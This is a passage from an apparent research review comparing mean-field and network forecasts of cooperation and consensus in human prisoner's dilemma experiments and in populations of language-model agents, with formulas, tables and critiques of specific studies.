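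These differences of about 8 percentage points are weak evidence for network reciprocity, because the reshuffled rounds always came after the students had experienced 51 rounds of declining cooperation, and the averages for fixed neighbours include the high starting levels. The brief recovery to 32 per cent in the 2010 experiment suggests that fixed neighbours encourage people to try cooperating again, but that the attempt soon fails.

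The experiment also wasn't a full test of the theory about hubs. The screen showed payoffs adjusted for the number of links, so that students couldn't tell how many neighbours each person had. A student next to a successful hub could not see its large total payoff, so even one who wanted to copy the highest earner would have had no special reason to copy the hub.

### What people responded to

Most participants do not seem to have copied their successful neighbours. In the 2010 lattice experiment, more than 70 per cent of moves matched the last move of the best-scoring neighbour. But with only two possible moves, some matches would happen by chance, and Grujić and colleagues found about as many after randomly rearranging the players on the lattice. In Traulsen and colleagues' data, the 2012 reanalysis found slightly more imitation than chance would produce, but defection was almost always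 the most successful strategy nearby, so anyone who defected appeared to be imitating.

In network experiments, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbours did, and sometimes less likely to. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. In the first part of their experiment, they classed 125 of the 169 volunteers as conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and 3 as people who always or mostly cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, and payoff differences did not predict a student's next move.

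A rule of this kind makes the network nearly irrelevant. Let s be the share of an agent's neighbours that cooperated in the last round. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p₀ + p₁s if it has just cooperated, and d₀ + d₁s if it has just defected. These probabilities are its response function. If every agent has the same degree, the share of cooperators in the next round is

x(p₀ + p₁x) + (1 − x)(d₀ + d₁x) + (p₁ − d₁)ax(1 − x).

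The first two terms are the mean-field forecast. Clusters affect the result only through the last term, which contains the assortment a. Suppose the probability of cooperating is 0.4 + 0.4s after cooperating and 0.25 − 0.1s after defecting, which are invented but plausible values. The mean-field forecast then settles at 31.6 per cent cooperation, and a constant assortment of 0.1 raises that to 33.3 per cent. In the copying models, by contrast, assortment can determine whether cooperation survives.

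*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) found that, with the mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators seen in experiments, the level of cooperation was the same in the mean-field calculation and on very different networks. A later experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues matched that prediction, except that cooperation declined slowly, which the model did not include.

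A mean-field forecast can therefore work well for people on a network if it starts from their measured responses. The replicator equation forecasts zero cooperation, but 20 to 35 per cent remained. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which refitted the Aragón data, puts the later level of cooperation at about 35 per cent on both networks.

Conditional cooperation also breaks up the edges of clusters. A conditional cooperator at the edge sees several defectors beside it and becomes more likely to defect, which exposes the cooperators behind it. In Nowak and May's model, an edge cooperator instead copies a higher-earning neighbour further inside the cluster. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) studied people who could move about on a grid. Clusters formed, then dissolved within a few rounds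 as the cooperators on their edges stopped tolerating exploitation.

People can protect a cluster of cooperators if they can cut their links to defectors. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when participants could change their links often, but failed when they could do so only rarely. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups started at 69.5 per cent cooperation on average. By round 15, cooperation had fallen to 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed links and to 57.0 per cent in groups that received random suggestions for changing their links.

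### When fixed neighbours did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found stable cooperation among people whose partners never changed. They suspected that earlier experiments had used payoffs too low for their networks. They arranged participants in rings, linked each person to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, and had them play the donation game.

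In the laboratory, 109 participants played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit of six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours and declined with reshuffled ones. Another 1,163 people, recruited online, then played 15-round games covering every combination of a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6 with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k). In the three combinations where b/c was greater than k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. When b/c equalled k, cooperation in the final round was not significantly higher than when b/c was below k.

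As the theory predicts, clusters formed only when b/c > k, in which case assortment rose above zero within a few rounds. Reshuffling the neighbours removed the effect, even with the same payoffs. Han, Battu and colleagues later used the same rings to test language models in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024).

To compare these results with the earlier ones, Rand and colleagues used a version of the rule for games that have no single benefit and cost. If the payoffs are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, the ratio that has to exceed k is

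(P + S − R − T)/(R + S − P − T).

In the donation game this is b/c. For payoffs of 7, 0, 10 and 0, it is 17/3, or 5.67.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Degree k | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, lattice | 3 | 4 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 8 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Declined |
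| Rand and colleagues, laboratory ring | 6 | 2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online rings | 4 or 6 | 2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online rings | 6 | 4 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, six other online settings | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6, at least equal to b/c | Declined |

The threshold explains most of the results in the table, and allowing for small populations strengthens that explanation. The finite-population formula from the previous section raises the threshold for Traulsen and colleagues' groups of 16 from 4 to 7, far above their ratio of 3. For a ring of 24 people with four neighbours each, the formula gives a threshold of 5.5, still below the ratio of 6 that Rand and colleagues used.

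Cooperation declined in the Aragón experiment even though its payoffs met the condition on both networks. Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment had only one run per network, and suggest that its high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. Experimentation is the stronger objection, because random switching breaks up clusters and raises the benefit needed for cooperation. The single run is not decisive, since a lattice of 625 people contains many separate neighbourhoods.

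A match with b/c > k also doesn't show that people in the rings copied high earners. Rand and colleagues note that a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour gains b and loses kc, so it has a net gain whenever b/c > k. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same threshold. But that explanation doesn't fit the Aragón experiment well either. Cooperators there could never lose points, because cooperating with a defector earned the same as mutual defection, yet most of them stopped cooperating.

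Fixed neighbours also let people reward and punish one another over time, which the reshuffled control prevents. This could sustain cooperation without copying, and cooperation should be easier to sustain this way with few neighbours and large benefits, the same conditions that satisfy b/c > k. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in their other settings despite fixed neighbours, and that the threshold still mattered after they controlled for b/c. Repeated play alone therefore cannot explain their results, but it may have contributed.

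The two accounts are easier to reconcile if people's responses depend on the payoffs. In the online rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at or below k, and 5.1 per cent of the time when it was above. Rand and colleagues calculate that switching at the lower rate raises the required b/c to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Their three favourable settings still met these requirements. A response function measured in one game can therefore give the wrong forecast for another, even with the same people and network.

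## How have the collective outcomes of AI agents been forecast with mean-field models?

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a forecasting method that measures how a single agent responds to different cues, then uses mean-field theory to work out what a population of such agents will do. This is possible because a language model can face the same situation thousands of times, starting afresh each time. Researchers estimating how people respond to their neighbours have only the few dozen moves that each volunteer plays.

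Most of these forecasts concern conventions, opinions or the spread of information. Agents in those settings have no private reason to go against the group, so the forecasts don't show whether agents would cooperate against their own interests. Forecasts of cooperation come from separate studies that simulate competition between strategies written by language models.

### Strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma

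In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The prompts requested 25 each of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into computer programs, and the language models had no further part in the experiment.

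The population has twelve agents. Each has one of the three attitudes and picks a random program of that attitude for every match. In each generation, every agent plays a 1,000-round match against each of the other eleven. One agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, then copies itself, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This is a Moran process, and it stops when all twelve agents share an attitude. The population is well-mixed because no network limits which agents can meet or replace each other.

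The forecast is the chance that each attitude takes over. If attitude made no difference to scores, that chance would equal the attitude's share of the starting population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The table shows how often aggression took over, as a range across models and three prompt styles. With noise, each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

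| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Expected if attitude made no difference | Two models, 2025 | Four models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Noise, meaning that moves sometimes flip by accident, usually helped aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because a defection may then be an accident rather than an attempt to exploit, so strategies that are aggressive but restrained can escape retaliation.

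A well-mixed population playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma would end in defection. These populations mostly avoid it because the matches are long. The cooperative and neutral programs tend to start by cooperating and then roughly mirror the opponent's last move, so aggression against them earns fewer points than cooperation. With ChatGPT-4o's programs from the most direct prompt, an aggressive agent averages 1.81 points per round against another aggressive agent and 2.09 against a cooperative one. A cooperative agent averages 1.55 against an aggressive agent and 3.00 against another cooperative one. If a large well-mixed population had only these two attitudes, cooperative agents would earn more once they made up over 22 per cent of it, and less below that, which makes the choice of attitude a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

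The threshold is higher among twelve agents, because a cooperative agent cannot play itself and so meets fewer cooperative agents than an aggressive one. With eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, each agent initially scores about 21.4 points per round in total across its eleven matches, whatever its attitude. Aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs from this starting point, almost exactly its initial share of the agents.

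With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote cooperative programs that scored better than its aggressive ones against all three attitudes. The replicator equation therefore predicts that aggression dies out from any starting mix. In the simulations without noise, aggression still took over in 12 per cent of the runs that began with eight aggressive agents, because chance can change the outcome in a small population.

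Placing the agents on a network could change forecasts like these. The Moran process is a form of birth-death updating, so when selection is weak, a cooperative agent and an aggressive agent that share a link have the same number of cooperative neighbours on average, about one each when cooperative agents are rare. On a network of degree 4, using the ChatGPT-4o payoffs, the cooperative agent earns 3.00 + 3 × 1.55 = 7.65 points per round, and the aggressive one earns 2.09 + 3 × 1.81 = 7.52. Cooperative agents could therefore spread from a small minority, whereas in a well-mixed population they would need to make up 22 per cent. Birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the donation game, but it can in a stag hunt, even when a cooperative agent has only one cooperative neighbour.

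Neither study checked its forecast against language models choosing their own moves, or against a population on a network. Willis and colleagues entered the programs in a tournament with strategies written by people, but this tested the programs rather than the population forecast. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an unresolved conflict with a later study by Willis and others, which used hundreds of agents and a different kind of selection and found that newer models made collective outcomes worse.

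### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, forecast whether a group of language models would agree on an arbitrary choice. Each agent holds one of two opinions with meaningless names. At each step, a random agent sees a list of all the other agents and their opinions, then picks one opinion to support. There are no payoffs, so this is not a social dilemma.

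Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when the group is unanimous. The researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at different values of m. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results fitted the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it always sides with the majority.

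If every agent responds to the same m, their choices produce a new average of 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group can settle only where the new average matches the old one:

m = tanh(βm).

With β = 0.8, applying the formula repeatedly shrinks a majority of m = 0.5, a split of 75 to 25, to 0.38, 0.29, 0.23 and so on down to 0. With β = 1.5, even a start of m = 0.1, or 55 to 45, grows to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and finally settles at 0.86, or 93 to 7. A start of −0.1 leads to −0.86. The dividing line is β = 1 because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small, so each step multiplies a small majority by about β. Just above β = 1, the final majority grows roughly as √(3(β − 1)).

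Mean-field theory therefore predicts a phase transition here, unlike in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The transition comes from agents amplifying the population average, and the theory leaves out the effect of local clusters on it. Suppose the agents sit on a square lattice and respond in the same way to the average opinion of their four neighbours. This is the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, and Lars Onsager's exact solution from 1944 puts its critical point at β ≈ 1.76. At β = 1.5, mean-field theory forecasts a majority of 93 per cent, but a large lattice would stay evenly split, with patches of each opinion. Clusters here prevent agreement that the theory predicts, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they can sustain cooperation that it rules out.

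Full agreement requires more than β = 1. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents quickly becomes unanimous only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below that threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size. For most of the models they tested, β also fell as groups got larger, so each of these models has a critical group size beyond which it does not quickly reach unanimity. This size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

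They tested the theory on groups of language models. In 20 runs with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached unanimity, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The time GPT-4 Turbo took to reach unanimity closely matched the theory, although the 1,000-agent result came from a single run. These groups were also well-mixed, since every agent saw every other.

### Forecasting which word wins

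Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured a more detailed response function. Their agents play a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers up to its last five games, which allows 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers took the probability of each word directly from the language model's output.

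Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing an agent with memory j. The forecast comes from the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term removes agents whose memory changes when they play, and the sum adds agents whose games leave them with memory k. The mean-field assumption is in the product x_i x_j, which treats two partners' memories as independent. This is correct for a large population with random partners. On a fixed network, two agents that keep playing each other remember the same games, so their memories are correlated and the product gives the wrong probability.

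The equation usually predicts that all agents end up using the same word. Flint and colleagues compared it with simulations in which randomly paired agents used the measured probabilities. In small populations, either word could win by chance. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, as the equation predicted. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the language model and the words. In one exception, large populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents often failed to agree on "less" or "more", which the equation also explained, since agreement on either word is unstable.

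An agent's first choice does not always predict these outcomes. Llama agents with no memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The method works because it accounts for how agents respond after they have played.

The researchers also ran some populations in which the language model generated every answer, and the results closely matched the simulations. These runs support the measured probabilities, and the comparison with the equation supports the mathematics. But all of these tests paired agents at random, so they could not reveal an error that appears only when partners stay the same.

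Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, explains why such checks tend to succeed. When all agents react to the same population-wide quantity, a forecast from averages is off only by sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents would cut the error to a tenth. When agents react to their neighbours instead, the error can persist or grow with the population, and the theory needs a correction such as the pair approximation.

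Some researchers nevertheless apply mean-field equations to agents with lasting neighbours. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) uses one to forecast the shares of correct, uncertain and hallucinating agents that answer a question together on a fixed network. Under certain conditions, the equation has only one stable outcome, so it forecasts the same final shares from any starting point. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) instead forecasts the network itself, using a mean-field equation for how agents form links, and compares the forecast with the average of 50 simulations.

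### How much does the network add?

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, compared a mean-field forecast with one that uses the actual links between agents. They simulated 9,600 communities of 32 language-model agents on fixed random networks and lattices. The agents answered a two-choice question, either a maths problem or a political statement, and exchanged messages for eight rounds. Some links were friendly and others unfriendly, and agents received messages from friendly and unfriendly links separately.

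In the network model, an agent's next answer depends on its persona, the question and its neighbours' current answers. The mean-field version replaces the neighbours' answers with the average across the whole community. The table shows how well each model predicted agents' next answers to political questions not used to fit the models. The score gives equal weight to agents that change their answer and agents that keep it, so a model that always predicts no change scores 50 per cent.

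| Language model | Mean-field | Network, equal pull and push | Network, separate strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 68.2% | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2% | 64.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 53.9% | 82.4% |

The middle version assumes that unfriendly neighbours push an agent away as strongly as friendly ones attract it. For three of the four models, it did slightly or clearly worse than the mean-field version, even though it used the right network. Including the network improved the forecast for all four models only when the response to each kind of link was also right. In the fitted model, friendly links had a much stronger effect than unfriendly ones.

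The best version also predicted answers on networks unlike those it was fitted on. On square lattices of GPT-4o-mini agents, given only their initial answers to political questions, it scored 83.5 per cent over the eight rounds, compared with 61.7 per cent for the mean-field version. It remained the most accurate method in communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

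The agents in this check were not well-mixed, and the mean-field version performed clearly worse. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of clusters alone, because the mean-field version also ignores which links are unfriendly. The scores are for individual agents, and a forecast could get many of them wrong and still get the community's overall split about right.

### A preregistered test of smooth responses

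Some mean-field models also assume that a population responds smoothly and in proportion to small changes in incentives. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published criteria for success and then tested a law based on this assumption on groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents. The law concerns how far a population strays from a target its overseers set, not whether agents cooperate.

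Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus of γ. A competing reward rose to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents could also earn up to one point for being in the same place as their neighbours. The law predicts that the group's average distance from the target is proportional to

Vg/γ,

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stays the same, doubling the bonus should halve the distance. The law applies only while agents remain spread out.

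Qian ran nine combinations of g and γ eight times each. The criteria required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for evenly scattered agents. Across the 72 runs, V never exceeded 4.85, and its median was 0. None of the nine combinations qualified, so Qian reports finding no setting where the law applies, rather than disproving the law. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller language model had also failed, in one case because the agents scattered almost at random regardless of the rewards.

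The Claude agents gathered in one place instead. When γ was greater than 12g, all 20 were at the target in every measured round. When the peak paid more, they usually gathered at or near it. Close to the boundary, the same settings could lead to either result. For example, at γ = 6 and g = 0.7, where the peak pays 8.4, seven groups ended up near the peak and one near the target.

Qian concludes that smooth mean-field models have no support in these populations. This doesn't count against mean-field theory in general, because the mean-field equation m = tanh(βm) also has two stable outcomes when β is above 1, and chance can decide between them if a group starts evenly split. The sharp switch doesn't require clusters, since a single agent comparing the two payoffs would switch at the same point. Qian describes the neighbour count as annealed, which suggests that agents' neighbours changed,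 so the test has little bearing on fixed networks.

### A mean field made of text

In *MF-LLM*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "mean field" for a written summary of what a population is doing. The summary starts blank. After each batch of agents acts, a language model rewrites it using the previous version and the latest actions. A second language model takes the summary and an agent's profile and generates that agent's next action. The method has no equation for a population average such as x or m.

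Mi and colleagues' mean-field method forecasts people's behaviour, using language models to stand in for them. They tested it on public responses to about 4,500 events on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Each simulation began with real responses and then continued on its own. The simulated responses were 47 per cent closer to the real ones than those produced by methods without a mean field, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Weibo users follow particular accounts, so the real population was not well-mixed, but the test compared the overall mix of responses over time, not who influenced whom.

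A written summary can contain more than an average, such as the fact that opinion has split into two camps. But every agent acting at a given moment reads the same summary, so one agent cannot learn from it that its own neighbours cooperate while another learns that its neighbours defect.

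## Do language-model agents cooperate more on fixed networks?

Language models have played a prisoner's dilemma with both fixed and changing neighbours in two experiments, and fixed neighbours did not reliably raise cooperation in either. Llama 4 agents cooperated slightly more with fixed neighbours on a lattice, but slightly less on a network with unequal degrees. GPT-4 agents cooperated less on a fixed ring than in a well-mixed population. Other studies compare one fixed network with another, so they can show whether the pattern of links affects cooperation, but not whether keeping the same neighbours does.

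### Llama 4 in place of the students

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reran the Aragón experiment with nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They replaced each student with one agent and kept the payoffs and both networks, the lattice and the network with unequal degrees.

The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. They told each agent to earn as much as it could and described its neighbours as human. After the first round, each agent saw its own and each neighbour's move and payoff from the previous round only.

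All nine models played on the fixed lattice. Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so the researchers used it for most of the remaining tests. They ran it on both fixed networks and on reshuffled versions, which followed the same sequence of partners as the human experiment.

| Network | Players | Cooperation, fixed | Cooperation, reshuffled | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Llama 4 | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 |
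| Unequal degrees | Llama 4 | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 |
| Lattice | Students | 36.8% | 29.2% | +7.6 |
| Unequal degrees | Students | 40.5% | 32.2% | +8.3 |

Each pair of runs differs only in whether partners stay together, so comparing them tests whether fixed networks increase cooperation. The comparison also avoids a possible confound in the original human experiment, where students may have carried discouragement from the fixed rounds into the reshuffled ones. An agent that sees only the last round can't do this.

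Llama 4 differs from the students in that the effect is positive on one network and negative on the other, and the two differences nearly cancel. The payoffs satisfy the equivalent of b/c > k on both networks, so unfavourable payoffs don't explain this.

Each of Llama 4's four averages comes from a single run. Agents react to their neighbours, so cooperation can rise or fall across a whole run, and only repeated runs can show by how much. If the agents were independent, the variation among them would put the standard error of each difference below one percentage point, and differences of about five points would be far too large to be chance. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran the fixed networks 20 times and got similar results each time, but they didn't repeat the reshuffled runs. The other eight models have no reshuffled runs at all.

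Redrawing partners in every round comes close to meeting the mean-field assumption. If Llama 4 responds to its neighbours in the same way in both conditions, the reshuffled averages are roughly what an accurate mean-field forecast would give. This may not be exactly true, because its measured responses were flatter under reshuffling. Using the reshuffled averages to forecast cooperation on the fixed networks would have been wrong by about five points, too low in one case and too high in the other. The errors in the copying models are much larger, since the forecast there can be zero when most of the population cooperates.

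### Cooperators that don't stay

A cluster can last only if its members keep cooperating, and Llama 4 agents rarely did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report how often agents repeated their last move, which lets us calculate how often cooperators stopped. On the fixed lattice, agents changed their move 42.1 per cent of the time, and 29.1 per cent of moves were cooperative. Agents started and stopped cooperating about equally often, so about half of the changes were cooperators stopping. A cooperator therefore stopped with probability 0.421/(2 × 0.291), or about 72 per cent.

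| Players and network | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, fixed lattice | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 4, reshuffled lattice | 18% | 26% |
| Llama 4, fixed, unequal degrees | 37% | 29% |
| Llama 4, reshuffled, unequal degrees | 42% | 33% |
| Students, fixed lattice | 51% | 28% |
| Students, reshuffled lattice | 53% | 19% |
| Students, fixed, unequal degrees | 53% | 32% |
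| Students, reshuffled, unequal degrees | 52% | 23% |

On the fixed lattice, agents that had just cooperated were no more likely to cooperate in the next round than agents that had just defected. In Nowak and May's model, a 3×3 block of cooperators is the smallest square that survives at high temptation. If the agents in such a block behaved like the average cooperator in this run, two or three of the nine would still be cooperating one round later, about as many as among nine agents picked at random.

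The lattice also had no steady cooperators around which a cluster might form. The standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 17.0 for the students. Identical agents that each cooperated at random 29 per cent of the time would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 51 rounds.

None of this was visible in the average level of cooperation, which fell early and then stabilised, much as it had among the students. That curve is easy to match. When the researchers replaced 60 per cent of the Llama 4 agents on the lattice with agents that chose at random, the typical error in the simulated curve fell from 9.8 to 4.9 percentage points. They conclude that language models can reproduce a human group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its members decide. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a population's average cooperation whether its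 cooperators form clusters.

It is unclear why fixed neighbours made even a five-point difference. The agents responded nonlinearly to their neighbours, and on the lattice their response after defecting sloped the opposite way from the students'. In a population like this, correlations between neighbours could raise or lower average cooperation without any lasting clusters. Differences between individual runs could also explain the gap.

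### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rings

The earlier experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. Han and colleagues had them play the donation game on the rings that Rand and colleagues had used with people. Han and colleagues asked each model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory, told it the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and promised it a dollar for every 300 points. Each run was a continuing conversation, so these agents had a record of earlier rounds, unlike the Llama 4 agents.

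Han and colleagues compared fixed and changing neighbours in one setting, in which eight agents had two neighbours each and the benefit was six times the cost. They ran each version five times. GPT-4 cooperated more in the well-mixed population, where neighbours changed, than on the fixed ring, whereas people did the reverse. GPT-3.5 didn't sustain cooperation on the ring, and its cooperation tended to rise one round and fall the next.

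In the other tests, groups of 25 agents played 15 rounds on a ring, with every combination of two, four or six neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in all nine combinations. GPT-4 cooperated often when it had two neighbours and the ratio was high, and much less when it had more than two and the ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours.

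Some of these settings could not have favoured cooperation even in theory. Han and colleagues compare the ratio with k, but the rule b/c > k is for large populations. The finite-population formula from Allen and colleagues, applied here to their rings, gives these thresholds:

| Agents | Neighbours | b/c needed | Tested ratios above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | No finite value | Not tested |
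| 25 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 and 6 |
| 25 | 4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 25 | 6 | 10.6 | None |

Six of the nine settings with 25 agents fall below the threshold, so low cooperation in those six is not evidence against network reciprocity. The fixed ring of eight is a fairer test. Its ratio of 6 is twice the threshold, yet GPT-4 cooperated less there than in the well-mixed population. However, the formula assumes agents that copy their neighbours and respond only weakly to payoffs, and the prompts did not tell GPT-4 to copy anyone.

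Payoffs also suggest that clusters were weak. In the donation game, cooperators earn more than defectors when assortment is greater than c/b, which was between 1/6 and 1/4 in the three favourable settings. Human cooperators did earn more in those settings, but among both GPT models defectors earned significantly more, so on the whole cooperators were not grouped closely enough to recover the cost of cooperating.

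Han and colleagues also measured how single agents reacted to four scripted neighbours. All four cooperated for the first five rounds, then one, two or three began to defect. GPT-4 and an early version of Claude cooperated at high rates at first, but almost stopped once only one neighbour still cooperated. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, cooperated about half the time or less throughout. GPT-4 and Claude showed strong conditional cooperation, which would shrink a cluster from its edges, as it did in experiments with people.

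Han and colleagues conclude that language models don't adjust to the network they are on. That is fair for GPT-3.5 but too strong for GPT-4, which responded to both the number of neighbours and the benefit. GPT-4 may have reacted to its instructions, though, as well as to what its neighbours did. In the sample conversation published with the first version of the paper, the model is told that it will be connected to the same people every round. This can't be true in a well-mixed population, so the wording presumably differed there.

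### Does the pattern of links matter?

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared cooperation on four kinds of fixed network, each with 50 agents who had about four neighbours on average. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and each had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. Each agent chose separately for each neighbour. The reported cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

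That share was 47.8 per cent over 20 rounds on a regular network, where every agent has four neighbours. Two of the others were small-world networks, made by linking near neighbours in a ring and then redirecting some links at random to create shortcuts. The share was 45.6 per cent with 10 per cent of links redirected and 36.7 per cent with half redirected. According to Qiu, the regular network's tight local groups protect cooperators, while shortcuts act as "vectors of exploitation" that let defection reach distant groups.

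Qiu's measurements of the networks contradict this explanation. The regular network, which had the most cooperation, has a clustering coefficient of 0.090, the lowest of the four, and an average distance of 3.0 links between agents. In a ring of 50 agents, each linked to the two nearest on either side, the coefficient would be 0.5 and the average distance 6.6 links. The regular network is evidently a random regular graph, with almost no local groups and many shortcuts.

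The payoffs allow a more direct check. A link pays 6 points in total when both agents cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. From the average payoff and the share of links with mutual cooperation, we can calculate how many links had only one cooperator, and then the share of all moves that were cooperative and the assortment. Because agents could treat neighbours differently, we define assortment by moves, as the share of cooperative moves that met cooperation minus the share of defecting moves that did.

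| Network | Clustering coefficient | Links with mutual cooperation | Cooperative moves (calculated) | Assortment (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.090 | 47.8% | 67% | 0.11 |
| Small-world, 10% redirected | 0.343 | 45.6% | 65% | 0.17 |
| Small-world, 50% redirected | 0.138 | 36.7% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Scale-free | 0.261 | 42.0% | 61% | 0.20 |

The regular network had the most cooperation and the lowest assortment, so clusters of cooperators can't explain its high cooperation. Clusters also didn't make cooperating more rewarding than defecting there, since a cooperative move earned 2.1 points on average and a defecting move earned 3.4.

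The differences between networks are small but probably real. Qiu repeated the comparison with two more random seeds, and with 100 and 300 agents. In all five comparisons, cooperation was highest on the regular network, lower with a tenth of the links redirected, and lower still with half redirected. It was lowest on the scale-free network in four of the five. Cooperation on the regular network ranged from 47.8 to 64.6 per cent across the three seeds, a wider range than the gap between networks within any one seed. Cooperation roughly falls as the number of links per agent becomes more unequal. This explanation fits the results better than clustering does, but Qiu didn't test it separately.

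Hubs had a larger effect. On a scale-free network with random personalities, agents cooperated mutually on 43.8 per cent of links. When Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a cooperative personality, the share rose to 67.5 per cent, and a competitive personality lowered it to 28.0 per cent. Much of this effect is probably direct, because the top five of 50 agents in a scale-free network of this kind are typically involved in about two-fifths of all links. Changing their behaviour therefore changes the measure even if no other agent reacts.

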